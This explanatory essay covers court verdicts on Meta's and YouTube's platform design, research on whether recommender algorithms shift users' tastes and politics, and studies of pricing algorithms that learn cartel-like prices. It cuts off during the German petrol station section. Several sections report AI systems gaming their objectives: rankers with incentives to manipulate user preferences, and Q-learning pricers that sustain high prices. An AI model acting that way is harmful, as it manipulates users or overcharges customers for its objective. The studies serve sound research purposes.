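In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, said the companies had hooked her as a child and caused her anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. Duffy reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* that the jurors also found the companies knew the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused her substantial harm. The jury assigned 70 percent of the responsibility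 to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. Meta had blamed a difficult childhood, and YouTube had argued that she used its service only briefly each day.

The damages came to $6 million. The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (AP, 2026). The verdict is still the only one in the Los Angeles series. The second trial ended in November when Snap, which makes Snapchat, settled with two teenagers who had already settled with the other companies (*Snapchat settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

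The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, $375 million in all. The judge had told jurors to count people under 18 who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of its risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The verdict therefore concerns what Meta told people about the risks, not which part of the platform created them.

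In August the New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled separately that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment. Meta said it would appeal, according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026).

Four states took Meta to trial that month in Oakland, California, over alleged harm to children. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the company settled with 52 attorneys general less than ten days into the trial. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing. A separate deal with Texas added $1 billion, according to WYSO's *Lights out, Instagram off?* (2026).

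The settlement leaves Meta's personalized ranking in place. Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* lists a two-hour daily limit, a night-time block and fewer notifications among the main changes for users under 18. Teenagers can also turn off autoplay or choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow.

### What the verdicts show about ranking

The Los Angeles jury divided responsibility between two companies but not among the features of their apps. The plaintiffs in these cases argued that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations were harmful together. A juror could find Meta negligent because of autoplay and midnight notifications, even without finding fault with the ranking. The verdict is evidence that the design as a whole harmed one young woman, but it cannot establish how much of that harm would have remained if the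 feed had put the newest posts first.

Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, objects to separating a platform's design from its content. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), he imagines an Instagram with the same scrolling, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, on which every video shows paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, so the features matter only because of what they deliver. This is a strong legal objection, because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. It is weaker as an argument about the effects of ranking. Ranking makes no real difference if every video shows paint drying, but on the real Instagram it determines which of many very different videos a teenager sees.

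Biedscheid's ruling comes closer to isolating the algorithms' effects. He found that Meta optimizes recommendations for engagement for all users, including teenagers, and that recommendations can create harmful feedback loops. But he treated recommendations, autoplay, endless scrolling and visible like counts as joint causes of harm to mental health. He accepted an expert's estimate that 21 percent of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies had not definitively established such effects. The estimate also covers all social media use, including on other companies' platforms, so it cannot isolate the effect of Meta's ranking.

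He was much more specific about sexual exploitation, and found that the greatest harm came from algorithms that recommended adults and adolescents to each other. In a June 2019 internal document, Meta staff reported that 26 percent of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. An employee wrote in 2020 that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80 percent of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director, testified that the product was very good at connecting people with their interests, including when the interest was little girls. The objective included likely engagement but not the danger to the child, as one would expect from Russell's account of missing variables.

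Biedscheid also found that WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, which does not recommend people or content, did not contribute to the nuisance. This supports the finding that recommendations were a large part of the danger, though it is far from a controlled comparison, because WhatsApp differs from Instagram in other ways and a psychiatrist had testified that predators use it too. The evidence also concerns a program that suggests accounts, not one that orders posts in a feed.

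The judge barred Meta from recommending minors' accounts to adults not already connected to them and ordered it to hide like counts by default. He also restricted notifications at night and during school hours, and limited minors to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined. He ordered no changes to how the algorithms choose and rank content. He left content recommendations, autoplay and endless scrolling alone because they determine how users see other people's posts, and Section 230 and the constitutional right to free speech probably protect that. He also thought that restricting only Meta could damage it unfairly, and he called the state's proposals for the algorithm vague. These reasons concern what a court may order, so his refusal to change the ranking does not show that it is harmless.

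To measure how much of the harm the ranking causes, researchers would need to change the ranking for some teenagers and keep autoplay, notifications and scrolling the same for everyone. Teenagers who choose the settlement's chronological feed, or whose parents choose it for them, will probably differ in other ways from those who don't, so comparing the two groups may not isolate the ranking's effect.

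## X and YouTube: whether feed algorithms change their users

Researchers have run experiments on adults in which they change only the ranking of an app's feed. Most of these experiments measure political opinions, and they help test a claim in Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell argued that a program built to maximize clicks can get more of them by changing what people like, so that they become easier to predict, instead of just showing them what they already like.

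*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on an online forum, quotes Russell's argument at length. He argues that a predictable user is worth more because the recommender program can supply items that the user will almost certainly click. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the program learns to push users towards extremes. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

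According to the post, a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but today's systems probably don't. Making people more predictable is hard, so any gain would probably be too small to distinguish from noise, and showing people what they already like would earn more. It also distinguishes changes in taste from new information. A viewer who discovers a new YouTube channel will click on its next few videos, but their tastes may not have changed.

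Russell's argument therefore holds only if the program gains by changing its users and can learn how to do so.

### Why the planning horizon matters

Suppose a ranker can show a user either a balanced feed or a narrow one. The balanced feed earns an average of 0.5 clicks per step and leaves the user's tastes alone. The narrow feed earns only 0.4, because the user finds it a bit dull. But each step carries a 0.2 chance that the user acquires a taste for it, and from then on it earns 0.8. (All these numbers are invented.)

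The chance that the user has not yet changed by step *t* is 0.8^(*t*−1), so the narrow feed's expected clicks at that step are

0.8 − 0.4 × 0.8^(*t*−1)

Over *T* steps this adds up to 0.8*T* − 2(1 − 0.8^*T*).

| Steps | Clicks from the balanced feed | Clicks from the narrow feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.21 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 14.02 |

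A ranker that counts only the next click will choose the balanced feed. If it has to keep one feed for four steps or more, the narrow feed gets more clicks, about 40 percent more over 20 steps.

Reinforcement learning often sets the horizon with a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1. A click one step ahead is worth γ, a click two steps ahead is worth γ², and so on. With no end date, the balanced feed is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) and the narrow feed 0.8/(1 − γ) − 0.4/(1 − 0.8γ). The narrow feed is worth more whenever γ is above 0.625.

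The forum author's doubt about noise concerns the 0.2 chance of changing the user at each step. If that chance were only 0.01, the narrow feed would need 62 steps to come out ahead, and γ would have to exceed about 0.97. A program would also need far more data to detect such a slow effect.

But a ranker that counts only the next click can change people too. If the narrow feed earned 0.6 at the start instead of 0.4, this ranker would choose it, and the user's tastes would change just as often as before, but as a side effect. A ranker has a reason to accept fewer clicks now in order to change the user only if it also counts later clicks.

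### A short-sighted program inside a longer loop

David Krueger suggests that builders can make a system myopic, which would seem to solve Russell's problem, but his own research found that doing so is harder than it sounds. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied programs that alter the data they later receive. They call an incentive "present" if altering the data would improve the program's performance, and "hidden" if the program would not learn to exploit it even with unlimited training.

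In one of their tests, a program plays a game against its own previous move. In each round it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and the one it made in the round before.

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always adds half a point now and takes away a whole point in the next round. A program that always defects therefore averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. A fully short-sighted program should still defect every time. Despite its name, cooperation here represents giving up clicks today to have an easier audience tomorrow.

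Simple learning programs almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and his co-authors then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once. It regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with duplicates of the best 20 percent and randomly adjusts the training settings. Each copy still learned only from its current reward, but with large populations the programs often ended up cooperating. Cooperating put a copy in a better position by the time the outer loop compared scores, so the loop kept copies that happened to cooperate.

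Even without an outer loop, one standard learning method cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so cooperation tended to occur in rounds with good rewards, and it attributed those rewards to cooperating.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and farther. The extra drift appeared only in programs that were more than 60 percent accurate, so less accurate programs apparently could not exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues point out that they built the drift into the simulation. The experiment shows that an outer loop such as population-based training can speed up the drift, but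 it doesn't measure how easily real readers change.

They tried to remove the incentive by rotating programs among several copies of the environment, so that no program benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Real feeds also have outer loops. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video app Kuaishou tune the weights in their ranking formulas by automated search. If such a search compared settings over several weeks, it could favour one that changes users, even though the underlying models only predict a user's next action. Nobody has published evidence that a company's search has had this effect. This kind of loop is weaker than population-based training, which also copies a program's learned parameters.

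### Simulated users whose tastes can move

Russell later worked with Carroll, Dragan and colleagues on a far more cautious version of his argument in *Human Compatible*. Their 2022 paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over a longer period. They acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate users' preferences in practice.

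Each simulated user has a taste, represented as a direction on a circle, and gets more value from items that point the same way. Users also adjust their tastes towards what they expect the recommender to offer, a pattern the researchers took from an economic model. All the users' tastes started near 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly when their tastes pointed in certain other directions, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their tastes that way.

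To judge the result, the researchers scored each user's choices in three ways: by the user's tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Random recommendations stand in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
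| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced about 31 percent more engagement than the short-sighted one. But judged by users' original tastes, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, though much less.

In the last row, the objective also includes the other two scores, so the program loses points for moving users away from their original or undisturbed tastes. The penalty worked much as Drexler's argument about bounded objectives predicts, while the task and the direct channel stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues call the drop in engagement slight, but the score fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or nearly 30 percent.

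The penalty also has a conceptual problem, because people's tastes change for good reasons too. A recommender that kept a teenager's musical taste fixed for ten years would score well for matching the teenager's original tastes. The researchers acknowledge this and treat their measures as warnings that a shift needs checking. They also say they chose a setup in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ.

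### YouTube's recommenders that plan ahead

YouTube has described several recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, so long horizons are more than a theoretical possibility. YouTube chooses videos in two stages. Several programs each pick a short list from millions of videos, and a ranker then orders the candidates.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the programs that pick candidate videos. When the program recommends a video, its reward includes what the user does over the next 4 to 10 hours. It keeps a summary of each user's interests and updates it as the user watches, so it could in principle learn that one video makes a user more interested in others. In one live test, improving how it chose several videos at once raised viewing time by 0.85 percent.

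At that time, YouTube's ranker still used immediate engagement to rank videos. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a three-week test in which, for a small share of users, the ranker instead used estimated engagement over a period of days. The researchers kept the neural network's structure and inputs the same. Users who got the long-term version spent more time engaged per session.

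This study is close to the ideal test of Russell's claim because it compares short and long horizons on real people. But the researchers reported only engagement. If they had also surveyed the users about their interests before and after, they could have checked whether the extra time came from better suggestions or changed tastes.

By 2024 a ranker that plans ahead was running on YouTube's home page, its short-video feed and the page where people watch videos. It orders videos by

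[*p*(click) / (*p*(click) + *p*(leave))] × lift

where *p*(click) is the chance that the user clicks on a video when considering it, and *p*(leave) is the chance that the user gives up on the page. *Lift* is the difference between the future satisfaction YouTube expects if the user clicks and if the user leaves. Suppose video A has a 0.3 chance of a click, a 0.1 chance that the user leaves, and a lift of 2. Its score is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Video B has chances of 0.2 and 0.3 and a lift of 4, so its score is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. YouTube would show B first, though the user is more likely to click on A.

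The ranker also accounts for what users do elsewhere on YouTube, since a user who leaves one page may come back through another. When Wu and colleagues removed the value of leaving the watch page from the calculation, satisfaction from that page's suggestions rose by 0.2 percent, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46 percent.

In the first live test, a simplified version of the new ranker raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21 percent over the old one. The formula with *p*(leave) added another 0.66 percent. These gains are worth a lot to a company of YouTube's size, but they are tiny compared with the gains from changing the user, which were 40 percent in the worked example and 31 percent in the simulation. If YouTube's ranker had found an easy way to make people more predictable, the gains would probably have been larger. But the tests lasted only weeks, and might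 have missed a slow change in tastes.

The objective in these later tests was a measure of satisfaction, which is probably a better proxy than clicks. The incentive to change users remains, because a program can also raise satisfaction by making users easier to satisfy.

Planning ahead is also difficult in practice. *RecoMind* (2025) describes the move from ordinary prediction to reinforcement learning as costly, risky and demanding for companies. The gains it reports are within a single session, which is little time to change a user's political views.

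### Audits and experiments on YouTube

If YouTube's recommender pushed people towards extremes, following its suggestions should lead to more extreme videos than people choose for themselves. This is hard to test because people's choices and the program's suggestions influence each other. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, separated the two with automated accounts, or bots. Some bots watched the same videos as a real user. Others chose among YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules, to estimate what the user would have seen by leaving the choice to YouTube.

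On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users did. The difference was largest for users who watched a lot of partisan videos. The researchers also switched bots with partisan histories to moderate videos. The sidebar suggestions lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, whatever the bot had watched before, while the home page changed more gradually.

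Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's viewing mostly reflects their own preferences and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect. They limit this conclusion to the period since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so it does not contradict complaints about earlier years. Hosseinmardi told the Annenberg School for Communication that accusations against the algorithm "hold some merit" but that users have significant control over what they watch (*The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*).

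These results count strongly against the idea that YouTube now leads the average viewer to extremes. They are weaker evidence on whether YouTube changes users' tastes, because the bots have no tastes to change. A real user's history already includes the effects of years of recommendations, but the method treats that history as the user's own choice.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu et al., 2025) describes four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people watched real YouTube videos on a site the researchers had built to resemble YouTube. The researchers gave some people balanced recommendations and others politically slanted ones. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on people's views on policy. Exposure was short, so the experiments cannot rule out an effect that builds up over months.

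### The experiment on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment that found an effect. The researchers ran it without help from X, formerly Twitter, by using the choice between two feeds that users had in the summer of 2023. The "Following" tab showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The "For you" tab used X's algorithm, which reordered those posts, hid some of them, and added posts from other accounts.

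The researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and answering a second survey, on average seven weeks later. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second. About 85 percent said they had kept to their feed always or most of the time. Among those who let the researchers check through a browser extension, 89 percent were on their assigned feed.

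The design combines two experiments. About three quarters of the participants, 3,759 people, already used the algorithmic feed, and random assignment switched it off for about half of them. The other 1,206 used the chronological feed, and random assignment switched the algorithm on for about half of them.

| Measure | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
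|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Finds the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Uses X as much as before or more | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It also made them 5.5 points more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these views.

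The estimates are imprecise because the group that switched the algorithm on was fairly small. For the Trump question, the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.8 to 10.2 points, so the true effect could be negligible or about twice the estimate. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index, which avoids selecting only the answers that changed. The index shifted by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. If the algorithm had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance 0.4 percent of the time.

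Party identification, reported well-being and *affective polarization* (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one) stayed the same in both experiments. Opinions changed mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

### Why switching the algorithm off did nothing

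The researchers found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. They first recorded the top 100 posts in each participant's two feeds with the browser extension and classified them with a language model. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common in both, as expected when 46 percent of the participants were Democrats and 21 percent were Republicans, but the algorithm increased their share by only one percentage point.

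The feeds differed much more in who wrote the posts. News organizations supplied 26.7 percent of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3 percent in the algorithmic one. Political activists' share was higher in the algorithmic feed, at 27.3 percent compared with 21.5 percent, and entertainment accounts' share was about 9 points higher. The average post in the algorithmic feed had over 13,000 likes, compared with fewer than 2,800 in the chronological feed.

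People who switched the algorithm on began following some of the accounts it showed them. They were 3.7 points more likely to follow conservative accounts than people who stayed on the chronological feed, and the increase was largest for conservative activists. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so by the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had not.

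Following a few new accounts can change a user's feed a lot. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, then adds two activists who each post 20 times a day. The activists now supply 40 of the 140 daily posts, or 29 percent of the chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off does not remove their posts.

Only switching the algorithm on had an effect. Its longtime users had already followed the accounts it promoted, so switching it off removed little of those accounts' influence. The survey results fit this explanation. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave answers similar to those of people who had used it all along.

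Another possible explanation is that the two groups already differed. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and used X more for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, people who turn off an algorithm because they want control may also react differently when it returns.

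Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter about nine months before may not fully explain the conservative tilt. The researchers cite an earlier study that found a tilt towards right-wing content after Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, long before Musk owned the company. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, attributes the effect to engagement. On this view, the algorithm promoted whatever drew the most responses, which happened to be conservative content in that place and year, so another country's feed might lean the other way.

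### What other feed experiments found

The X experiment changes the interpretation of the best-known study of Meta's platforms. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months. These users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarization or political attitudes.

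The Meta study tested only switching the algorithm off, which had no detectable effect on X either. Meta's users could have kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to years before. The study therefore shows that a chronological feed is a weak remedy, at least over three months, but not how much the algorithm had already influenced users. Many people nevertheless took the result as evidence that feed algorithms have little influence on politics.

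Studies in which people leave a platform entirely suggest the same. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized on political issues. But leaving removes the accounts a person follows and everything else on Facebook along with the algorithm, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Milli and colleagues (2025) studied whether people want what the algorithm selects. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, they compared posts from Twitter's engagement-based feed with posts the same users would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed more posts that expressed anger or hostility towards the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. Reordering posts by what users said they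 wanted to see reduced the hostile content, but it may also have favoured posts that agreed with the reader.

Milli's study is direct evidence that engagement was a poor proxy for what Twitter's users said they wanted. Facebook's formula had the same problem.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. After ten days, people who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

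This result may differ from the finding that X's algorithm left affective polarization unchanged because the experiments altered different things. Piccardi's extension targeted only hostile posts, while switching feeds also changes the amount of news, entertainment and activism, and the effects of these changes could partly cancel out. Together the results suggest that ranking can change how people feel about their opponents, but that the ranking X used in 2023 did not do so measurably.

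### Small shifts and large audiences

These effects are small for any one person. Most people who switched X's algorithm on would have given the same answers without it, and none of the studies found people changing parties. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is not a harmful extremity by the definition used for the other cases. X's ranker has a direct channel, a doubtful proxy and millions of users who react to it, yet its average effect is modest, which is evidence against the idea that these features together always lead to disaster.

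Small shifts matter more because so many people use X. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that about 21 percent of American adults, or 54 to 55 million people, say they use it. If a million users like those in the experiment switched the algorithm on, about 55,000 more of them would find the Trump investigations unacceptable, with a plausible range from 8,000 to 102,000. Occasional users would probably change less, since they see less of the feed. Nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades after seven weeks.

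An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If an algorithm drew one user in 1,000 into a violent movement and did not affect the rest, a survey of 5,000 people would probably miss the effect. The experiments covered adults' political opinions, so they provide little evidence about the harms to teenagers that courts have examined.

None of the studies shows a system that plans to change its users. The results on X can be explained by a ranker that promotes posts people respond to now, and by readers who then follow the accounts that posted them. This corresponds to the version of the worked example in which the narrow feed earns 0.6 clicks from the start, so even a ranker that counts only immediate clicks chooses it. YouTube does have rankers that plan ahead, but the published tests of them measured engagement and satisfaction, not changes in what users liked.

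## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

A program that sets a shop's prices is designed to maximize profit, which is what the shop wants, whereas engagement is a doubtful stand-in for what a feed's users want. The pricing program affects customers directly, because they face each new price as soon as it is posted. Any harm falls on those customers, whose interests are not part of the program's objective.

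Competition normally keeps prices down. If two petrol stations on the same road both charge a lot, either can win customers by charging a little less. A cartel is an agreement not to undercut one another, and competition law forbids it. Economists have asked whether two pricing programs, each designed to increase its own firm's profit, could arrive at cartel-like prices without any agreement.

### How two programs learn to set prices

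In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with two firms, each using a pricing program. In every period, each program simultaneously chooses one of 15 prices, and a fixed formula determines how many customers buy from each firm. The programs cannot exchange messages. They start with no knowledge of the market, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

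Each program uses *Q-learning*, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table of estimates, *Q*(*s*, *a*), each of which predicts the total profit, now and later, from charging price *a* in situation *s*. The situation is the pair of prices the two firms charged in the last period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. After each period, the program revises only the estimate it has just tested:

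new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *π* is the profit the program has just earned, *s*′ is the new situation, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the highest estimate in the table for that situation. The learning rate, *α*, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. The discount factor, *δ*, is 0.95.

To make the numbers concrete, suppose the market has 1,000 potential customers and each product costs $1 to make. A program with a learning rate of 0.15 estimates that undercutting its rival is worth $6,000. It tries the cut and earns $355, but the rival cuts its price too, and the best estimate for the new situation is only $5,500. The program's new estimate is

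0.85 × 6,000 + 0.15 × (355 + 0.95 × 5,500) = $5,937

The estimate falls even though $355 is a good profit for one period, because the price cut led to a worse situation.

The programs also have to try prices that look bad, or they would never correct a mistaken estimate. At first they choose every price at random, then gradually make fewer random choices. In the main experiment, the chance of a random price is 67 percent after 100,000 periods and about 2 percent after a million.

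### Prices well above the competitive level

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the *profit gain*:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The competitive profit is what each firm earns when both choose their most profitable price for a single period, given the other's price. The monopoly profit is what each would earn if one owner set both prices. Δ is therefore 0 for competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. In the market with 1,000 customers, each firm earns $223 at the competitive price of about $1.47 and $337 at the monopoly price of about $1.92. If both firms charge $1.78, each earns $323 and Δ is just under 0.9.

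The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, running 1,000 sessions for each. The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent for every combination. In the main experiment it was 85 percent with two firms, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. Random changes in demand lowered the gain only to between 70 and 80 percent, but it fell below 60 percent when a competitor entered and left the market at random.

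These profits come from customers. At $1.78, they pay 21 percent more than the competitive price, and the demand formula implies that only 828 of the 1,000 buy anything, compared with 943 under competition.

When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to later profits, the profit gain fell to 16 percent. Programs with no memory of past prices also stayed close to the competitive level. These results suggested that the high prices depended on the rival's expected next move.

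### Why a price cut does not pay

After both programs' behavior had stabilized, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single period to see how the other would respond. The other program also cut its price. When both had been charging $1.78, it dropped its price by about 13 percent, to roughly $1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods.

The table shows what such a cut would earn in the market with 1,000 customers. The profits are calculated from the researchers' demand formula, but the prices' return to $1.78 is a simplified version of what they observed.

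| Period | Cutter's price | Rival's price | Cutter's profit | Change from $323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.62 | $1.78 | $355 | +$32 |
| 2 | $1.54 | $1.54 | $250 | −$73 |
| 3 | $1.62 | $1.62 | $279 | −$44 |
| 4 | $1.70 | $1.70 | $304 | −$19 |
| 5 | $1.74 | $1.74 | $314 | −$9 |
| 6 | $1.78 | $1.78 | $323 | $0 |

The algorithm that cuts its price gains $32 in the first period, then loses $145 over the next four. Even after discounting the later losses, it ends up about $100 worse off. If its rival had stayed at $1.78, it could have kept the lower price and earned the extra $32 every period. In the experiment, the cut lost money overall in more than 95 percent of cases.

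Calvano and colleagues call the rival's response a punishment. They therefore consider the result collusion, which economists define by both high prices and the threat that keeps them high.

### Whether the programs are really punishing each other

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. Prices were again high, and a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. But when a program was forced to *raise* its price, the rival usually cut its price, just as it did after an undercut. In about nine pairs out of ten, the programs' rules led back to the same long-run prices from every starting point. The return to high prices therefore doesn't show that the rival was responding to cheating.

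They then froze each program's rules and calculated the best plan against it, allowing many price changes instead of one. On average, this plan earned 17.5 percent more than keeping prices high. They conclude that prices stay high because neither program ever tries the better plan. A real rival might keep learning and make the plan less profitable, so a cheating firm might not earn the extra 17.5 percent.

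In another test, each program faced an opponent that would charge a high price until the program undercut it, then a competitive price forever after. A program that accounted for this threat would not have undercut the opponent, but 77 percent did so within four periods.

The dispute matters more to regulators than to customers, who pay $1.78 in either case. Calvano and colleagues suggested that regulators could obtain a firm's pricing program and test it for collusion. But regulators who look only for a price drop after a cut could mistake an ordinary return to old habits for a threat.

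### Whether it could happen outside a simulation

The programs learn slowly. With moderate settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which would be about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning learns to collude too slowly to matter for a firm's objective, and that the result assumes competitors are committed to the same algorithm. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) points out that a real firm would also lose substantial profits if it explored by setting prices at random for so long.

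Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the programs take a long time to learn, but note that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle. Firms could also train their programs in simulation first, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo. This works less well for pricing, because each pair of programs learns its own way of coordinating. When the researchers matched programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. The programs then regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

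*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) found instead that the high prices disappeared when programs left the setting they had trained in, and that further learning didn't restore them. But limiting the programs' available strategies made collusion survive the move, so a designer's choices could bring the problem back.

The results also depend on the algorithm's details. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude at all, and says there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. That is a good reason not to apply the 85 percent figure to any real market. But firms that avoid Q-learning may well use more advanced algorithms, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that such algorithms sometimes learned collusive prices much faster in the same simulated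 market. In those runs each program's strategy was a best response to the other's, so the 17.5 percent objection would not apply.

### German petrol stations before and after adoption

Real petrol stations provide better evidence of how pricing algorithms affect customers. Pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017, and its developers said that most users let it set prices without human input. Germany also publishes stations' prices, so a program can detect a rival's price cut almost at once. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) compared stations' margins (the price they charge minus what they pay for the fuel) before and after they adopted the software.

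No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station altered its prices, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather (Clark and Ershov 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the changes happened in the summer of 2017, when the software came onto the market.

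A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because a station might adopt the software when its business is already changing. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether any one station would, because the brand's policy should depend much less on conditions at a single station.

| Stations compared | Change in margins |
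|---|---|
| Adopters overall | up about 15% |
| Stations with no local competitor | no increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, only some adopt | no increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, all adopt | up almost 40% |

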